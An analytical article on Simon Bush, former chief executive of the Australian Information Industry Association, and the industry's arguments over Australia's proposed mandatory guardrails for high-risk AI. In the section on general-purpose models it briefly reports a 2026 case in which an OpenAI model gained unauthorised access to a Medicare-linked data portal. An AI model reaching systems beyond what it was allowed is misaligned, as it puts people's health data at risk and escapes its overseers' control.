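# Simon Bush and the Australian technology industry's position on mandatory AI guardrails

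## Who Simon Bush is and what the Australian government proposed

Simon Bush is an Australian government-affairs executive who headed the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), a trade body for technology companies, from September 2022 to the end of July 2025. During that time, the Australian government was deciding whether to legally require companies that build or use high-risk artificial intelligence to test it, be open about it and be accountable for it. It called these requirements mandatory guardrails and proposed ten of them in September 2024.

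Bush spoke for industry in that debate, sometimes in his own words and sometimes through submissions he signed as chief executive, and the two differ in emphasis. In an AIIA (2024) media release on the day of the proposals, he urged the government to move "as quickly as possible" to enact the guardrails. Four weeks later he signed the AIIA's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), in which the association asked the government to narrow the guardrails.

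### Career

Bush has a degree in political science and came to the technology industry from politics and government relations. He was a senior policy adviser to a federal cabinet minister in the 1990s, then corporate affairs director at the consulting firm Accenture, and founded a consultancy in 2003, according to the technology news site InnovationAus. He later ran the Australian Home Entertainment Distributors Association, whose members included Disney, Sony and Warner Bros. He joined the AIIA in September 2019 as head of policy and advocacy, and three years later its board chose him to replace Ron Gauci as chief executive.

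In that job he pressed federal and state governments for bolder technology policy and smarter use of their purchasing power. Brookes wrote in *AIIA chief Simon Bush steps down* that he was also at times "a vocal critic" of the Labor government's lack of dedicated funding. He said goodbye at an awards ceremony in Sydney at the end of July 2025, as Everingham reported in *The Gig Guide*. He is now senior director of government affairs and public policy at ServiceNow, a US business software company, so the AIIA's statements since he left are not his.

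### The AIIA and its members

The AIIA is a not-for-profit founded in 1978. Its stated aims include "a favourable business environment for our members", which is normal for an industry association and relevant when reading its submissions. InnovationAus calls it "vendor-led", meaning led by sellers of technology. Its members include start-ups, universities, telecommunications companies, data centres, consultancies, and multinational software and hardware firms.

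It is less clear how much of the industry the AIIA speaks for. In its October 2024 submission, the AIIA said it reached around 90% of the more than one million people who work in the Australian technology sector. The submission gives no method for this figure, which presumably counts the staff of member organisations, who need not share the association's view of AI law. In a later self-description, which the event organiser Terrapinn carries in *Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA)*, the association says only that its members employ "a significant share" of more than 900,000 technology professionals. Elsewhere the AIIA says that 87% of its members are small and medium Australian businesses. This is compatible with the 90% figure, since a few very large members can employ most of the staff.

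Large firms hold seats on the AIIA's governing bodies. Its *ACT Council*, which represents its interests in the Canberra region, has included people from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, SAP, Accenture and KPMG. The AIIA's *National Board of Directors* lists directors from Dell, IBM, Telstra and Lenovo, and from smaller companies such as Vault Cloud. Robert Hillard of Deloitte chaired the board when it appointed Bush, and Angela Fox of Dell chaired it when he left.

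The guardrails would bind companies like these. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the proposals paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, including inside their own organisation. A cloud company that trains a model, a consultancy that adapts it for a bank and the bank that runs it would each meet at least one definition, and would have duties if the use counted as high risk. So the AIIA knows first-hand how AI reaches customers, and its members have a financial stake in how many duties there are and how widely they apply.

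### From discussion paper to proposals

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, opened the process in June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI*. In it, he described its purpose as surveying the existing rules in Australia and overseas, identifying possible gaps and offering options for filling them. The consultation ran from 1 June to 4 August. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, and several hundred people attended online town halls and roundtables.

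The Australian government replied in January 2024 with its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. Almost all submitters wanted the government to act against the harms of AI. They broadly agreed that voluntary promises from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm, and that low-risk uses should not face onerous rules. But industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, through amendments or guidance from regulators, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new laws or a dedicated AI Act. Submitters named at least ten bodies of existing law that might need updating or clarifying. One open question was whether a person who makes a deepfake with AI can be liable for misleading and deceptive conduct.

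The government concluded that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent" AI harms before they happen, and that some of those harms are hard or impossible to reverse. For example, if a program that screens job applications marks down women, discrimination law gives a rejected applicant grounds for complaint afterwards, but she can use it only if she learns why she was rejected. A preventive (*ex ante*) rule would require the developer to test the program for bias before selling it.

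In its interim response, the government undertook to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, but did not promise them. It would consult on "the case for and the form of" the guardrails, with a focus on testing, transparency and accountability. Its guiding principles were to put people and communities at the centre while avoiding disproportionate burdens on business. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, Husic listed three immediate steps: writing a voluntary safety standard with industry, working with industry on options for labelling AI-generated material, and setting up an expert group to help develop the mandatory options.

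The expert group had twelve members. It first met on 2 February 2024, and its term ran to 30 June. According to the terms of reference reproduced in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), the group was to advise the department on "options for mandatory guardrails" that would make AI in high-risk settings safe. The members agreed that AI differs from other software in ways that warrant a specific regulatory response.

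On 5 September 2024 the government published the proposals paper and the Voluntary AI Safety Standard together. The paper proposed a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails and three ways of putting them into law, and the public had four weeks to comment. The government's language was stronger than in January, when it had written that existing law did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, sometimes qualifying the claim with "likely". In September the department called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for dealing with those risks.

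### The ten guardrails

The department drew heavily on the European Union's AI Act and on a bill then before the Canadian parliament. Under its proposal, an organisation that develops or deploys high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, covering who is responsible for what, what training staff receive and how the organisation will comply with the rules;
2. look for risks to people, communities and society before the system goes into use and throughout its life, and remove or reduce them;
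3. secure the system against attack and keep its data in order, which means data that is lawful, suitable for the purpose and of known origin;
4. test the system against measurable criteria before release, and keep watching it afterwards;
5. make sure that a qualified person can understand the system and step in or, where live supervision is impractical, review and reverse what it did;
6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them and when they are dealing with an AI, and make its best effort to keep AI-generated content detectable;
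7. give people whom the system affects a way to complain and to contest the outcome;
8. share information along the supply chain, so that developers describe a system's data, abilities and limits to deployers, and deployers report failures back;
9. keep records from which outsiders can check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that ends in a certificate of compliance, before the system goes on the market, and repeat it periodically and after significant changes.

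Not every organisation would do all of this for every system. The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever could best control the risk. A company that offers its model only through an online interface keeps the model on its own machines, so only that company can fix a fault in the training. If a company releases its model for anyone to download, a deployer can alter it, and more of the responsibility may shift to the deployer.

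The department also proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can be used for many tasks, including some their developers did not plan for. Developers would have to test these models for dangerous abilities, and any organisation training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities would have to disclose the training run to the government.

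The department asked how far a deployer could adapt a model before becoming a developer itself, and how to spare small firms some of the record-keeping. It also left open whether developers, independent third parties or government bodies would perform the conformity assessments, and the answer might change as Australia gained more qualified assessors.

### The voluntary standard

The first nine items in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) have the same headings as the first nine mandatory guardrails. The tenth replaces the conformity assessment with a recommendation that organisations engage their stakeholders throughout the life of the system and evaluate their needs, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The department also called early stakeholder engagement critical in the mandatory proposals, but did not make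 it a separate guardrail there.

The swap removes the certificate, and a worked example in the standard illustrates what replaces it. A fictional manufacturer, ManufaxCo, wants to put AI accident detection into its warehouses. Because a failure could injure someone, the manager responsible asks a second technical team inside the company to assess the system before the full roll-out. That team finds that machines and their operators could block the cameras' view, so the company moves the cameras and plans an audit six months later. The assessment is useful, but the company chooses the assessors and doesn't have to show the result to anyone outside. If such a system counted as high risk under the mandatory scheme, ManufaxCo would have to show that it complied with the guardrails before using it. Even then, the developer might do the assessment itself, depending on whom the department allowed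 to assess.

The standard is also for all organisations in the AI supply chain, whatever their level of risk, while the mandatory guardrails would cover only high-risk uses and general-purpose models. In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (2024), Husic described the standard more narrowly, as guidance for businesses "where their use is high risk". Most of the standard's detailed advice is for deployers, because they make up most of the Australian businesses involved with AI and had told the department that they needed the most help. It includes advice on procurement, so that a business buying an AI system can write the guardrails into the supplier's contract. The department left the more technical guidance for developers to a later version.

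The standard is voluntary, although its text often uses the word "must". The department meant it partly as preparation, to indicate "what future legislation may look like". Husic said it would give businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails", which implied that the decision had been made. But according to the standard's disclaimer, the publication "does not indicate commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular course of action". On 21 October 2025 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a simpler successor, the *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which has six practices instead of the ten guardrails.

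### The AIIA's part in the drafting

In its release of 5 September 2024, the AIIA credited the proposals to the temporary expert group and described itself as an "active participant" in that group, but neither Bush nor anyone else from the AIIA is among the twelve members Husic named in *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). Eight of the twelve are professors, including the chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, the AI researcher Toby Walsh and Ed Santow, co-founder of the Human Technology Institute. The other four are the chair of the national AI standards committee, an authority on Indigenous cultural property, an intellectual property barrister and the head of the Gradient Institute, which works on ethical AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) likewise described a group of experts in fields such as law, ethics and technology, and did not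 mention industry associations.

The AIIA may still have dealt with the group. The department consulted industry while writing the proposals, and the experts could have heard from the association without making it a member. If so, "active participant" overstates its role. The phrase comes from the release's unsigned text, not from the remarks attributed to Bush. His ServiceNow biography mentions government advisory committees on AI but does not name them.

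The AIIA's part in the voluntary standard is better documented. The National AI Centre, the government body behind the standard, thanks ten partners in the acknowledgements for their "guidance and input into the consultation process", including the AIIA, the Tech Council of Australia, the consumer group Choice and the Ethics Centre.

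## Whether regulation helps or slows the adoption of AI

Bush's argument about AI rules was mainly economic. He argued that AI raises productivity and that Australia has been slow to adopt it, partly because of public distrust, so the government should judge its policy largely by whether more people and businesses end up using AI. The AIIA stated this conclusion most directly in its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence*, which Bush signed for a Senate inquiry in May 2024. It asked for regulation that supports "rapid adoption and investment" in AI "as the priority" while existing laws keep up with community expectations. Its list of aims for such regulation puts innovation and productivity first and the prevention of harm second.

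The three premises support putting adoption first only if one also believes, as the AIIA does, that existing law already deals with most of the harm. A rule that stops an employer from using a biased recruitment program, for example, may be worth having even though it reduces adoption.

### The productivity estimates

The AIIA argued for AI adoption before the government had proposed any rules. In March 2023 it published two papers with the consulting firm KPMG, a guide to using AI and a checklist for businesses. Bushell-Embling (2023) wrote in *AIIA publishes navigating AI report* that the papers called on organisations to take the lead in making the design and use of AI informed and transparent, and on governments to actively adopt AI and provide tools and frameworks for it in their own work. KPMG's *Navigating AI*, the firm's web page on the project, lists steps a company can take by itself,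 such as putting a senior executive in charge of AI, keeping track of the systems in use and routinely auditing algorithms.

Bush said at the time that this was urgent because AI, "alongside other digital technologies", was projected to add $315 billion to the Australian economy by 2028, and reaching that figure would take "confident adoption". Two months later he left out the other technologies. GovTech Review's *AIIA urges industry and government collaboration on AI* (2023) quotes him citing a CSIRO finding that AI can add $315 billion. KPMG's page also credits the whole sum to AI.

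In its May 2024 submission, the AIIA credited the Productivity Commission, the government's economic research body, with finding that AI could add $1 trillion to $4 trillion over the next decade. *Chapter 3* of the Australian Senate committee's final report attributes an estimate of $1.1 trillion to $4 trillion to the consulting firm McKinsey, which was estimating the effect of automation, including AI. The estimate is a cumulative total up to the early 2030s, but the AIIA compared this total with Australia's annual GDP of about $1.5 trillion, which makes the gain look much larger than it would in any one year.

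The premise could still be true despite these errors. The Productivity Commission told the same inquiry that AI would have a substantial impact on productivity and could ease some of Australia's long-standing productivity problems. A more recent estimate, in research carried by the data-centre company NEXTDC, is that adopting AI across industries could add up to $112 billion a year by 2030, although five industry bodies oversaw that work.

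The AIIA also gave examples of individual tasks, including an experimental algorithm that cuts the time a radiologist needs to calculate an organ's volume from 45 minutes to under one minute per patient. The association said this would give radiologists 44 more minutes a day, but that is the saving on a single patient. Gains like these are a good reason to want AI in hospitals, but they don't show how much a testing requirement would reduce them. The AIIA did not estimate growth with and without the guardrails.

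### How slowly Australia adopts AI

Bush told the Senate inquiry on 21 May 2024 that Australia ranked second-last in the world for deploying AI, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told*. The AIIA's submission, dated four days earlier, specifies that Australia was second-last of thirteen countries in a 2022 index from IBM. IBM sells AI systems and has had a director on the AIIA's board.

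The countries at the bottom of that index were only a few percentage points apart. Deccan Herald's *Indian, Chinese companies take lead in use of artificial intelligence* reports that 22% of IT professionals in South Korea, 24% in Australia, 25% in the United States and 26% in the United Kingdom said their organisation was actively using AI, compared with nearly 60% in China and India. IBM (2022) surveyed 500 people in each country, with a margin of error of plus or minus four percentage points. Australia was therefore clearly far behind China and India, but the survey cannot show that it was behind the United States.

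The figures were also old by the time of the hearing. The interviews took place in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and a newer edition of the index had been out for four months. In that edition, IBM (2024) put Australia at 29%, ahead of Spain at 28% and France at 26%, though it still described all three as lagging markets. Bush could have made nearly the same point with the newer numbers, but he could not have called Australia "second-last".

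Others at the inquiry shared his general view. According to the University of Adelaide's *AI is the technology of our time* (2024), Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, told the senators in July that Australia had been "very slow" to move to an AI-enabled economy. He pointed to billions in spending by Canada, Singapore and South Korea. South Korea was the only country below Australia in IBM's 2022 index, so either the money had not yet taken effect or public spending is a poor guide to how many companies use AI. Australia did better on AI job advertisements, according to the committee's report. It ranked third in 2022, and the share of all advertisements that were for AI jobs had grown more than sevenfold since 2014, roughly double the growth in comparable countries.

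### What makes Australians wary

Almost everyone in the debate accepted that distrust holds adoption back, but they disagreed about what caused the distrust. In their 2023 guide, the AIIA and KPMG reported that only 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI. Dhawal Jaggi, a KPMG partner, said in iTnews' *How governments and businesses can build trust in and realise the potential* that "without trust there is limited user adoption". The government's June 2023 discussion paper attributed low adoption partly to low public trust. Its interim response described the lack of trust as a "handbrake", a word that UTS's *Staying AI safe* (2024) also used.

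In its submission to the senators, the AIIA called people's fear of AI "technophobia". It attributed this fear to the unknown, a growing detachment from human contact, and sensational and biased media coverage. As evidence, it reported that, by its own count, a prominent national broadcaster had published four fear-based AI stories for every benefit-based one since the start of 2024. It did not name the broadcaster, give the number of stories, or explain how it had sorted them. Even a careful count would not establish bias, because a story about scammers who clone voices could count as fear-based and still be accurate and useful.

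The AIIA's remedies were mostly educational. It wanted a public body to raise awareness of AI and encourage "safe play" with low-risk tools, small grants for people to retrain, and an academy for public servants. Education helps if people distrust AI because they do not understand it, but the AIIA also conceded in its submission that badly run government projects in AI and automated decision-making had worsened public perception. The best-known example is Robodebt, a federal scheme that used automated calculations to raise debts against welfare recipients, many of them wrongly. It came up often at the events that KPMG and the AIIA held around Australia in 2023, including one in Canberra where Bush was a panellist. KPMG's *Navigating AI* (2023), the record of those events, attributes the failure to automation without accountable human oversight and states that AI played no role. The distinction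 is fair, but someone who received a false debt notice has good reason to be wary of the next automated decision, whichever kind of software makes it. Two of the government's later guardrails, on human oversight and on the right to contest an outcome, address this kind of failure.

Bush also named the government's own consultation as a cause. "Australians are nervous and fearful of AI adoption", he told the senators, and the government was not helping by "running a long public process proposing AI regulations to stop harm". By default, he said, this produced "a fear and risk narrative". KPMG and the AIIA published the 34% figure in March 2023, before the consultation opened in June, so Bush could claim only that the process made existing fear worse. Supporting that claim would require evidence that trust fell while the consultation was running, and neither his reported testimony nor the submission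 contains any.

A survey result that the AIIA itself publicised also points the other way. KBI.Media's *AIIA Supports Government's Risk Based Framework to AI Regulation*, which reproduces an AIIA release of January 2024, gives a second result from the KPMG guide: 71% of Australians believed that the government should create guardrails. People who want rules may still find a long discussion of risk unsettling, but the prospect of getting those rules seems unlikely to be a main source of their fear.

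More recent figures suggest that widespread use of AI can coexist with distrust of it. Australian MP's *AI Policy Whitepaper*, drawing on 2025 research, reports that 49% of Australian employees use AI at work, 96% of consumers have concerns about it and 81% of Australians want the government to play a stronger role in overseeing it. The 49% cannot be compared with IBM's 24% to measure growth, because IBM's figure described companies rather than workers. Even so, the figures weaken the simple version of Bush's third premise. A more careful version may hold for decisions that people cannot check. An employee can check an email drafted by a chatbot, but a patient or loan applicant usually cannot check a decision that a system makes about them. Trust probably matters more in cases like theirs, which the guardrails were largely meant to cover.

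### A long process or quick rules

When Bush complained about the consultation in May 2024, he thought that talk of regulation was feeding public fear. Less than four months later he thought regulation would help to calm that fear, and he was urging the government to enact the guardrails quickly. In its release of 5 September 2024, the AIIA said it wanted them in place before the next election. The release cites a July 2023 Ipsos survey in which Australians were among the most apprehensive people in the world about AI, and presents sensible guardrails as a way to give businesses and consumers confidence. Bush linked the guardrails to slow economic growth and said it was crucial to establish them promptly "to facilitate AI adoption".

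Both ideas appeared in the AIIA's earlier work. According to the KPMG guide that the association attached to its January 2024 release, existing laws can impose liability for harm but do not "proactively ensure" safe design or help to build trust. The same passage describes regulation as "an impediment" to AI development in Australia. In June 2023 Bush warned that strict regulation "in isolation from industry stifles innovation" and said that self-applied frameworks could work for many uses in transport and health. But he asked the government to consider a register of AI systems so that people could see where organisations were using them.

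Bush came closest to joining the two arguments in his reaction to the government's interim response in January 2024. He said industry would see regulation as a success if it both built public trust in AI and fostered investment and growth in the Australian AI sector. In August 2024 he welcomed a new policy that places binding obligations on federal agencies, "so they can't avoid the guardrails". The AIIA (2024) expected the policy to increase public trust and set an example for the rest of the economy, although it did not bind the AIIA's members in general.

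The May and September statements are compatible if uncertainty is what slows adoption. A hospital choosing software to rank emergency patients in mid-2024, for example, did not know whether the product would soon need a certificate or who would issue one, and it might sensibly have waited. Settled rules would end the wait and take the subject out of the news. The AIIA's survey of technology buyers offers some support for this, since chief information officers were more worried about changes in government policy than about competitors. Kate Pounder, then head of the Tech Council of Australia, made a similar point in January, saying in iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* that clarity about regulation is good for business and consumer confidence. Husic left the timing open when he declared the era of self-regulation over but declined to give a date for the new rules, Brookes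 reported in *Light on and late*.

This explains much, but not all, of what Bush and the AIIA said in May. He objected then to the amount of attention going to a "regulatory model" instead of to innovation, and a faster process would not have resolved that objection. The submission objects to "a rush to discuss ethics, risks of harm" and other worries, which is a complaint about the subject of the discussion and does not fit well with a complaint about slowness. It supports guardrails on testing, transparency and accountability only "in principle", and only where they refer directly to international standards. None of these conditions appears in Bush's September remarks. Perhaps an actual proposal, with a definition of high risk that the AIIA called clear, had reassured him.

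Enacting rules quickly also conflicts with other AIIA goals. In 2023 it had asked for meaningful participation by industry, and consultation takes time. In its October 2024 submission on the guardrails, the AIIA supported clear, risk-based rules but asked for a framework "flexible enough" to foster innovation. Companies have more difficulty predicting what a flexible rule will require of them, so flexibility removes some of the certainty that quick enactment was supposed to provide. Measures that build trust can also discourage investment. An independent safety check might reassure patients but be too expensive for a small developer, and Bush's January test provides no way to choose between trust and investment in such a case.

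The Voluntary AI Safety Standard avoided some of these difficulties. The AIIA welcomed it in the September release because organisations could begin using good practices without waiting for Parliament. The mandatory guardrails did not become law before the May 2025 election, so it remains unknown whether they would have given people the confidence that Bush expected. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* now refers to "targeted laws where needed".

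### Money and the replies at the hearing

Bush told the senators in May that the attention going to regulation would be better directed at supporting innovation and Australian capability. He cited that month's federal budget, which had about $39 million for AI, "none of it going to industry". The breakdown in Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* largely supports his claim. The full $39.9 million over five years included $21.6 million to move the National AI Centre into the industry department, $11.5 million for the department's analysis and coordination, and funding for a permanent advisory body. But the centre's work includes helping small and medium businesses to adopt AI. A separate $17 million program, announced in December 2023, was funding up to five centres to advise such businesses, and the government named the grant recipients in the month of the hearing. Industry was getting some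 help, though very little compared with the billions that van den Hengel mentioned.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales and a member of the government's expert group, agreed with Bush about funding. "The biggest risk Australia faces is the risk of missing out", he told the same hearing, complaining that comparable governments were investing billions in AI research while Australia was not. But he also asked the government to consider a central AI regulator, and saw no need to choose between funding AI and regulating it. He has since made a similar case in a speech covered in UNSW's *Dangerously unprepared* (2026), arguing that Australia was falling behind in its use of AI and failing to put safeguards in place.

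Joe Longo, who chaired the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, told the senators that ASIC had taken an insurer to court over its use of AI in setting premiums, and that AI was helping criminal gangs overseas run scams in Australia. Dudley-Nicholson reported that he called for dedicated laws, but his quoted words are more tentative. He said "maybe we do need more regulation", though nobody yet knew what it should look like. In his opening statement, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 21 May 2024*, Longo (2024) stressed that the laws ASIC administers are technology neutral and already apply to what AI systems do.

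Longo later moved closer to the industry's position. In Capital Brief's *ASIC chair Joe Longo favours light touch approach to AI regulation* (2025), he agreed with the Productivity Commission that AI regulation should proceed cautiously, although he thought its analysis of the risks and opportunities lacked detail. He also said businesses could take many steps without waiting for regulation or government policy. If he is right, unsettled rules were a smaller obstacle to adoption than Bush suggested in September 2024.

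## Which AI uses should count as high risk, and what companies should have to do

The effect of the guardrails on adoption would depend largely on how many AI systems they covered. In September 2024 the AIIA called the government's definition of high risk clear, but in its October submission it called the principles behind that definition "too ambiguous" and proposed a much narrower test.

### The government's six principles

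The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed principles instead of a fixed list of high-risk uses, though it asked whether a list would be clearer. An organisation would look at what its system was for, and at what else people could foreseeably do with it, and consider:

- (a) the risk to a person's human rights, unless there is a justification for the interference;
- (b) the risk to a person's safety and to their health, physical or mental;
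- (c) the risk of damage to a person's legal position, of defamation, or of something comparably serious, such as losing access to housing or finance;
- (d) the risk to groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- (e) the risk to the Australian economy, society, environment or rule of law;
- (f) how severe and how widespread the harms under (a) to (e) would be.

The AIIA objected that a company could not tell whether its system had to meet one principle, several or all of them. It feared that, if one was sufficient, principles (a) and (e) were broad enough to cover uses with little real risk. The worry is reasonable, since almost any popular product could conceivably affect the economy. But the department had written that organisations should consider the principles "as a whole", which suggests weighing them against each other. That partly answers the AIIA's question,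 but two careful companies could still weigh the same factors and reach different results.

The AIIA also complained that principle (f) had no measure of severity. The department had suggested considering who would be harmed and how many, what the consequences would be, how likely the harm was and how well any safeguards worked. These are sensible factors, but the department did not say how much harm would make a use high risk.

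The Human Technology Institute (2024), which Ed Santow co-founded at the University of Technology Sydney, shared some of this concern. In its *Submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, it warned that even conscientious companies would make mistakes. It recommended a risk matrix that would also count a system's public benefits, and a right to ask a regulator to review a company's assessment of its own system. The AIIA also wanted a way to settle disagreements, but its example was a developer who thinks a listed use is not high risk. The institute's review could also correct a company that had wrongly decided its system was not high risk, and the institute suggested making the review compulsory in some contexts, such as weapons.

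### The AIIA's test of imminent harm

The AIIA wanted a "distinctively high bar". A system would be high risk only when there was "a clear and imminent threat of harm", with the emphasis on principle (b), health and safety. The government would also keep a short list of prohibited or restricted uses, which it would review on a schedule and could amend through delegated legislation (rules made under an existing Act, without passing a new one).

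The association gave four examples for the list:

- manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities or using subliminal techniques;
- social scoring that decides by itself whether someone gets a public or private service;
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime solely from a profile;
- reading emotions at work or in education for strictly punitive purposes.

The imminence test would not cover most of the listed uses. If a landlord turns a family away because of a social score, the harm is serious, but the family is not in imminent danger. The AIIA presumably meant that listed uses would automatically be high risk and that the test would apply to everything else, although it wrote "only".

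All four examples closely resemble practices that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans. The Act also has a longer list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, education and credit, for which companies may sell AI systems if they meet certain duties. The AIIA's examples of high risk were so close to the banned practices that they left little for this middle category.

CHOICE, a consumer organisation, wanted to ban social scoring, manipulation and facial recognition in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). For other uses, it supported the government's principles because they were more likely than a list to cover future uses. Lists do need updating. For example, the EU has added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus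 on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

A list can also cover too much. The Human Technology Institute gave the example of an AI tool that manages a hospital's stationery, which would be high risk if the list included all of healthcare. The same list might omit a supermarket system that matched shoppers' faces to their social media profiles, because supermarkets seem harmless. The institute therefore wanted the setting to be one of several factors in judging risk.

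The AIIA had taken a broader view in its May 2024 submission to the Senate inquiry, which named recruitment, targeted job advertising and the operation of critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity, as high risk. None of these is among the October examples, and the AIIA gave no reason for leaving them out. The October list was not exhaustive, so the AIIA did not formally withdraw its earlier view.

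### Three cases under both definitions

Neither the department nor the AIIA applied both definitions to the same cases, so the comparison here is independent analysis and not the position of either.

The department gave a CV-screening tool as an example of a high-risk system, because a tool that decides whether someone is suitable for a job can affect access to work and discriminate against certain groups. The tool would also be high risk under the AIIA's May position, but not under its October test, since nobody is in imminent danger and recruitment is not among the four examples.

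Suppose the tool rejects one in twenty of the qualified women who would otherwise be interviewed. An employer that would have interviewed twenty such women in a year interviews nineteen and probably doesn't notice. If a thousand employers of that size use the tool, a thousand women a year miss out on an interview, though no single rejection looks like an emergency. Principle (f) includes the number of people affected, which an imminence test leaves out.

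The AIIA gave customer service chatbots as an example of a potentially low-risk use. A shop's use of a chatbot that only answers questions about deliveries would probably be low risk under the department's principles too. The AIIA and the department differ over the general-purpose model behind the chatbot. Under the department's proposal, the company that trained the model would have duties even if every shop used it harmlessly.

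The result changes if the chatbot can make decisions. An electricity retailer might let it choose which customers get extra time to pay. That affects access to an essential service, so it falls under principle (c). The imminence test might apply if the chatbot could disconnect a household that relies on electric medical equipment, but it would not apply if the chatbot failed to tell thousands of poorer customers about a discount.

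Cyber defence software that sorts security alerts for a human analyst would probably not be high risk under either definition. If a hospital let the software disconnect any computer that appeared infected, a mistake could cut staff off from patient records during an operation. That risk would bring the system under principle (b) and quite possibly under the imminence test. But the AIIA also proposed a "whitelist" of uses that serve the public good, with cybersecurity as its example. A system on that list would be exempt even if it met the test.

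An imminence test works well for something like a faulty braking system, where it is clear who is in danger and when, but badly when each decision does a little harm or the harm takes years to appear. Even harm to health, which the AIIA most wanted to emphasise, is often not imminent. The department warned that differences in diet between populations could bias a bowel screening product. If such a product missed a few cancers, the patients might not find out for years.

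The AIIA could reply that discrimination, consumer and medical device laws already deal with harms like these, and that a narrow test is easier to apply. But it also asked for a list that covered clear risks to human rights and privacy, which usually build up gradually. Andrew Charlton, a minister in the industry portfolio, has since warned that AI could "quietly erode" existing protections, for example through automated decisions about people's financial welfare that nobody can explain. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* lists AI safety at work and a review of consumer law among the government's current priorities, but the law scholar Henry Fraser notes that the government has abandoned the high-risk guardrails.

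### General-purpose models

The AIIA opposed treating every general-purpose model as high risk. It argued that risk depends on use, so a company should have duties because it uses a model to do something dangerous, not because the model could do many things. It also warned that heavy early regulation could stifle innovation. Ben Brooks likewise wanted the government to tailor its obligations to specific AI systems, according to the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. CHOICE, by contrast, wanted all general-purpose AI classed as high risk and some uses banned. The Human Technology Institute had not reached a conclusion.

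The department wanted to cover the models themselves because nobody can foresee everything people will do with a highly capable one, and by the time a risk becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. But this reasoning applies only to highly capable models, and the proposal covered others too. The department described the category as "advanced, highly-capable" models, then defined a general-purpose model as any that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes. That definition would include a small model that summarises emails and drafts replies, so the AIIA was right to object to it.

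But it did not suggest another way to separate powerful models from weak ones. In May the AIIA had criticised the EU's threshold, which classes a model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The AIIA argued that this wrongly equates computing power with risk, and that models of any size can be biased or spread misinformation. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but it weakens the AIIA's later argument that small language models are often low risk.

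AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, have made the problem harder. In 2024 the department described their abilities as limited or at an early stage. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Presumably nobody intended the model to be used this way, so a definition based on intended uses would have been less help than one based on what the model could do once it was running.

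The government's November 2026 plan falls between its own 2024 proposal and the AIIA's position. It would place duties on developers of the most advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). This would leave out the small models that the AIIA was worried about, but the largest developers would have duties whatever their customers used the models for.

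### An exemption for cyber defence

The AIIA argued that defenders need AI to keep up with increasingly sophisticated attacks, and that new rules should not slow them down. Its premise is stronger now than in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*, the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, has warned that frontier AI is cutting the time it takes to exploit a weakness from days to hours, and advises organisations to adopt AI for their defence. A hospital that had to wait months for a certificate before installing an AI defence system might be less safe in the meantime.

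But this supports fast approval more than a general exemption. An agent that can find weaknesses in its owner's network may be able to find them in someone else's, and it often needs extensive access to do its job. If it makes a mistake, or an attacker takes control of it, its defensive purpose will not limit the damage.

The two precedents the AIIA cited are also narrower than its proposal. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, excludes cybersecurity technology from its high-risk category only if the technology is not a substantial factor in a consequential decision about a person. Recital 55 of the EU Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity from just one category, the safety components of critical infrastructure.

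The Human Technology Institute opposed a similar blanket exemption for defence and national security bodies, though it did not discuss the AIIA's proposal. It pointed to Australia's work health and safety law, which lets the head of the defence force exempt specific activities with a minister's approval. For example, the military does not have to report deaths and injuries immediately during overseas operations, but the rest of the law still applies. The government could treat cyber defence the same way, letting companies withhold details that would help attackers while still requiring them to test their systems.

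### Audits

The AIIA did not want the government to make third-party audits compulsory. It proposed letting companies with the necessary capacity show that they complied through their own internal processes. It argued that AI auditors had no agreed professional standards and no governing body to enforce them, so a compulsory audit could delay a product without making it safer. The department had not proposed compulsory third-party audits either, but had left open who would do the assessments.

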